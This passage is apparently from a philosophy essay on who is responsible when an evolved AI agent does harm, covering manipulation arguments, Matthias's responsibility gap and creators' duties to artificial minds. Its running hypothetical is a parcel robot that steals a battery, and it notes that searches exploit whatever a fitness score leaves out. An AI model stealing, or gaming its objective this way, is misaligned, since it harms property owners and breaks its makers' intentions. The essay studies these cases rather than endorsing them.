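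Kearns argues that Diana's plan either helps to make Ernie unfree or doesn't. If it does, the argument can't be extended to people whom nobody planned. If it doesn't, Ernie should seem just as unfree when the plan fails. Kearns describes one Diana who miscalculates, so that Ernie's life is quite different from the one she planned, and another who makes no plan and doesn't predict what he will do. He thinks only committed incompatibilists would call Ernie unfree in these stories. An engineer who runs an evolutionary search is usually much more like these two Dianas than like Mele's.

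### Three makers of the same robot

The parcel robot could have come from three kinds of maker. In each case, suppose the world is deterministic, the controller is the same, and the robot takes the battery after the same deliberation.

The first engineer has Diana's foresight. She works out that one candidate controller will steal this battery in three years and chooses it for that reason. The second engineer scores controllers by how many parcels arrive on time and doesn't foresee any theft. In the third case there is no engineer, and the controller arises among self-copying programs on an abandoned network where nobody sets the rewards.

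| Maker | Robot's responsibility, on Fischer's view | On Waller's view | If the zygote argument is sound | Who else answers for the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who foresees the theft | Responsible | Reduced | None | The engineer, for a theft she planned |
| Engineer who sets only a fitness function | Responsible | Not reduced | None | The engineer, for risks she should have foreseen |
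| Blind process | Responsible | Not reduced | None | No maker |

Only Waller's view leads to different verdicts on the robot in the two cases, because only the first engineer intended the theft. Deery and Nahmias would probably agree with Waller about the second engineer. With different random numbers, the search might have produced a robot that never stole, so the second engineer's choices are a poor predictor of the theft, and the robot's own decision is a much better one. Herdova's view is less definite, because the robot serves the second engineer's interests in general, but nobody ensured that it would steal.

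The verdict is harder to reach if an engineer writes a fitness function that rewards theft and leaves the method to the search. De Marco and Cyr report a similar example in which a mob boss orders a murder and a hitman decides how and when to commit it. The boss's decision better predicts whether the victim dies, while the hitman's better predicts how and when. Similarly, the engineer's fitness function may explain why the robot steals at all, while the robot's deliberation explains why it took this battery on this evening.

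Waller's view has an odd consequence for the second engineer's robot. Because the engineer intended it to deliver parcels but not to steal, it deserves less credit for a delivery but is no less to blame for the theft. De Marco and Cyr raise a similar problem with Sally, a kind woman. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of a killer so that she will kill her neighbour George. She does, and then kills another neighbour, Henry, who has seen her disposing of the body. The psychologists had not foreseen Henry's killing. Anyone who excuses Sally for George's death will probably excuse her for Henry's too, but Waller's view reduces her blame only for George's.

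Unlike the robot, Sally had a character of her own, which the psychologists erased. Some philosophers excuse her because the change bypassed her ability to judge and control what she valued. On their account, she would be just as innocent if a freak electrical storm had changed her. De Marco argues in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* that cases without a manipulator give these philosophers no reason to switch to a view like Waller's. The search did not bypass the robot's judgement, because the robot had none until the search was over. But if an engineer later overwrote the working robot's values, its position would be much closer to Sally's, and a disk fault with the same effect would excuse it just as well.

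The cases differ more sharply for the makers than for the robot. The first engineer is as guilty as someone who hires a thief. Her guilt need not reduce the robot's, since a hired thief and his employer can both be fully to blame for one theft. So the act may be the robot's own even though the engineer must also answer for it.

### The responsibility gap

The second engineer might say that it is unfair to blame her for something she could not predict. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) defends this claim for learning machines, including those that genetic algorithms produce. He argues that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives.

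With ordinary products, someone usually has this control. A person who burns down a house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it. Matthias thinks that operating instructions transfer control from the maker to the user by specifying what the product will do. A machine that learns while it works has no complete specification. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in a building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, who misses an important meeting as a result. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator chose this outcome or could have predicted it.

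According to Matthias, programmers lose control by degrees. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct each line. The designer of a neural network still chooses its layout, and the designer of a genetic algorithm chooses the symbols and what they mean. In genetic programming, he thinks, the designer loses even this control and becomes a "creator of 'software organisms'". People will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. He concludes that society faces a gap in which a machine does harm and nobody can justly be held responsible. *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies* names him and Robert Sparrow as leading defenders of this view.

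Matthias understates how much control the designer keeps. Even in genetic programming, a person chooses the operations that programs are built from, writes the fitness function, and decides whether the winning program is good enough to use. The lift manufacturer in his example could add a rule that sends a car to any floor where someone has waited five minutes, without knowing who will be waiting.

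The main reply to Matthias is that people who choose to run an unpredictable process answer for its foreseeable risks. A tiger's keeper must cage it because she can foresee that it may bite somebody, even if she cannot predict whom. She is responsible because she keeps the tiger, even though she does not control what it does. Matthias comes close to this reply in a note, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning of the dangers. He treats this as a separate point, but a manufacturer responsible in this way has to answer for the harm, and Matthias argues that we cannot identify anyone who does.

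Matthias also describes a program for diagnosing lung cancer that its makers designed to avoid missing cancers, even though this meant more false alarms. They could not predict which patients would get a wrong result, but they chose which kind of mistake the program would mostly make. He thinks they are not to blame if they state its limits clearly. That seems right, but the reason is that they handled the risk well. Makers who had ignored missed cancers would not have that defence.

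The reply depends on the difference between unforeseen and unforeseeable harm. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) asks who, if anyone, is responsible for unforeseen harm. The second engineer did not foresee the theft, but her score counted only parcels that arrived on time, and researchers have long known that searches exploit whatever a score leaves out. She could have tested how the robot treated other people's property when its power was low. She is therefore probably negligent, even though she could not have predicted the particular battery or evening. The first engineers to use evolutionary search had a better excuse because they knew of fewer examples.

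Several people may share this duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility gets harder to assign as a system grows more complex. One team might write the fitness function, another test the robot and a third send it into the street, and each could reasonably expect the others to have thought of theft. A company can reduce this problem by giving one person the power to stop a release and the duty to explain it afterwards.

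Some harm will remain that no careful person could have foreseen. Matthias mentions a technician who loses a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a radio signal that takes twenty minutes to arrive. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does with other accidents. Lawmakers can also make a company compensate victims when it is not at fault, as many do with people who keep tigers.

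If the robot is an agent that can deserve blame, there may be no gap in blame either. But the owner of the battery still needs somebody who can pay for it, and the robot has no money. Its company could not refuse to pay by arguing that the theft was the robot's own act, just as the van driver's employer could not refuse to pay for the fence.

### What a maker owes to what it makes

Makers may also have duties to the agents themselves. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that an artificial being with the same psychological and social properties as a person would deserve the same moral consideration. What it was made of and how it came to exist would not matter in themselves. They also argue that its maker would owe it more than a stranger would, because the maker is responsible for its existence and, to a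 large extent, for what it is like and how well its life goes. They compare this with what parents owe their children.

Makers owe something to the beings they create, though an opponent might say that the beings owe their makers, since they would have had no life without them. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine someone who builds a robot with a mind like a person's and pays ten dollars a month to maintain it. The owner later decides to spend the money on a magazine subscription instead and tells the robot to be grateful for the time it has had. This is a bad excuse, just as it would be if parents gave it for killing their child.

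The argument applies to an engineer who sets a fitness function as well as to one with Diana's foresight. Parents have to look after their children even though they do not choose their characters in detail. Similarly, an engineer who could foresee that her search might produce an agent with a mind would have duties to that agent even if she had no particular agent in view. She could have further duties if she chose its traits, for example by picking a controller that she knew would make its robot miserable.

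The designer's duties might begin before the search is finished. A genetic algorithm deletes almost all of its candidates, which is harmless if they are only strings of digits. If they were beings that could suffer or had an interest in continuing to live, she would owe something to each of them, including those that scored badly. If a blind process had produced the same beings, nobody would owe them the special duties of a creator, but anyone who found them and could switch them off would still have to consider their interests.
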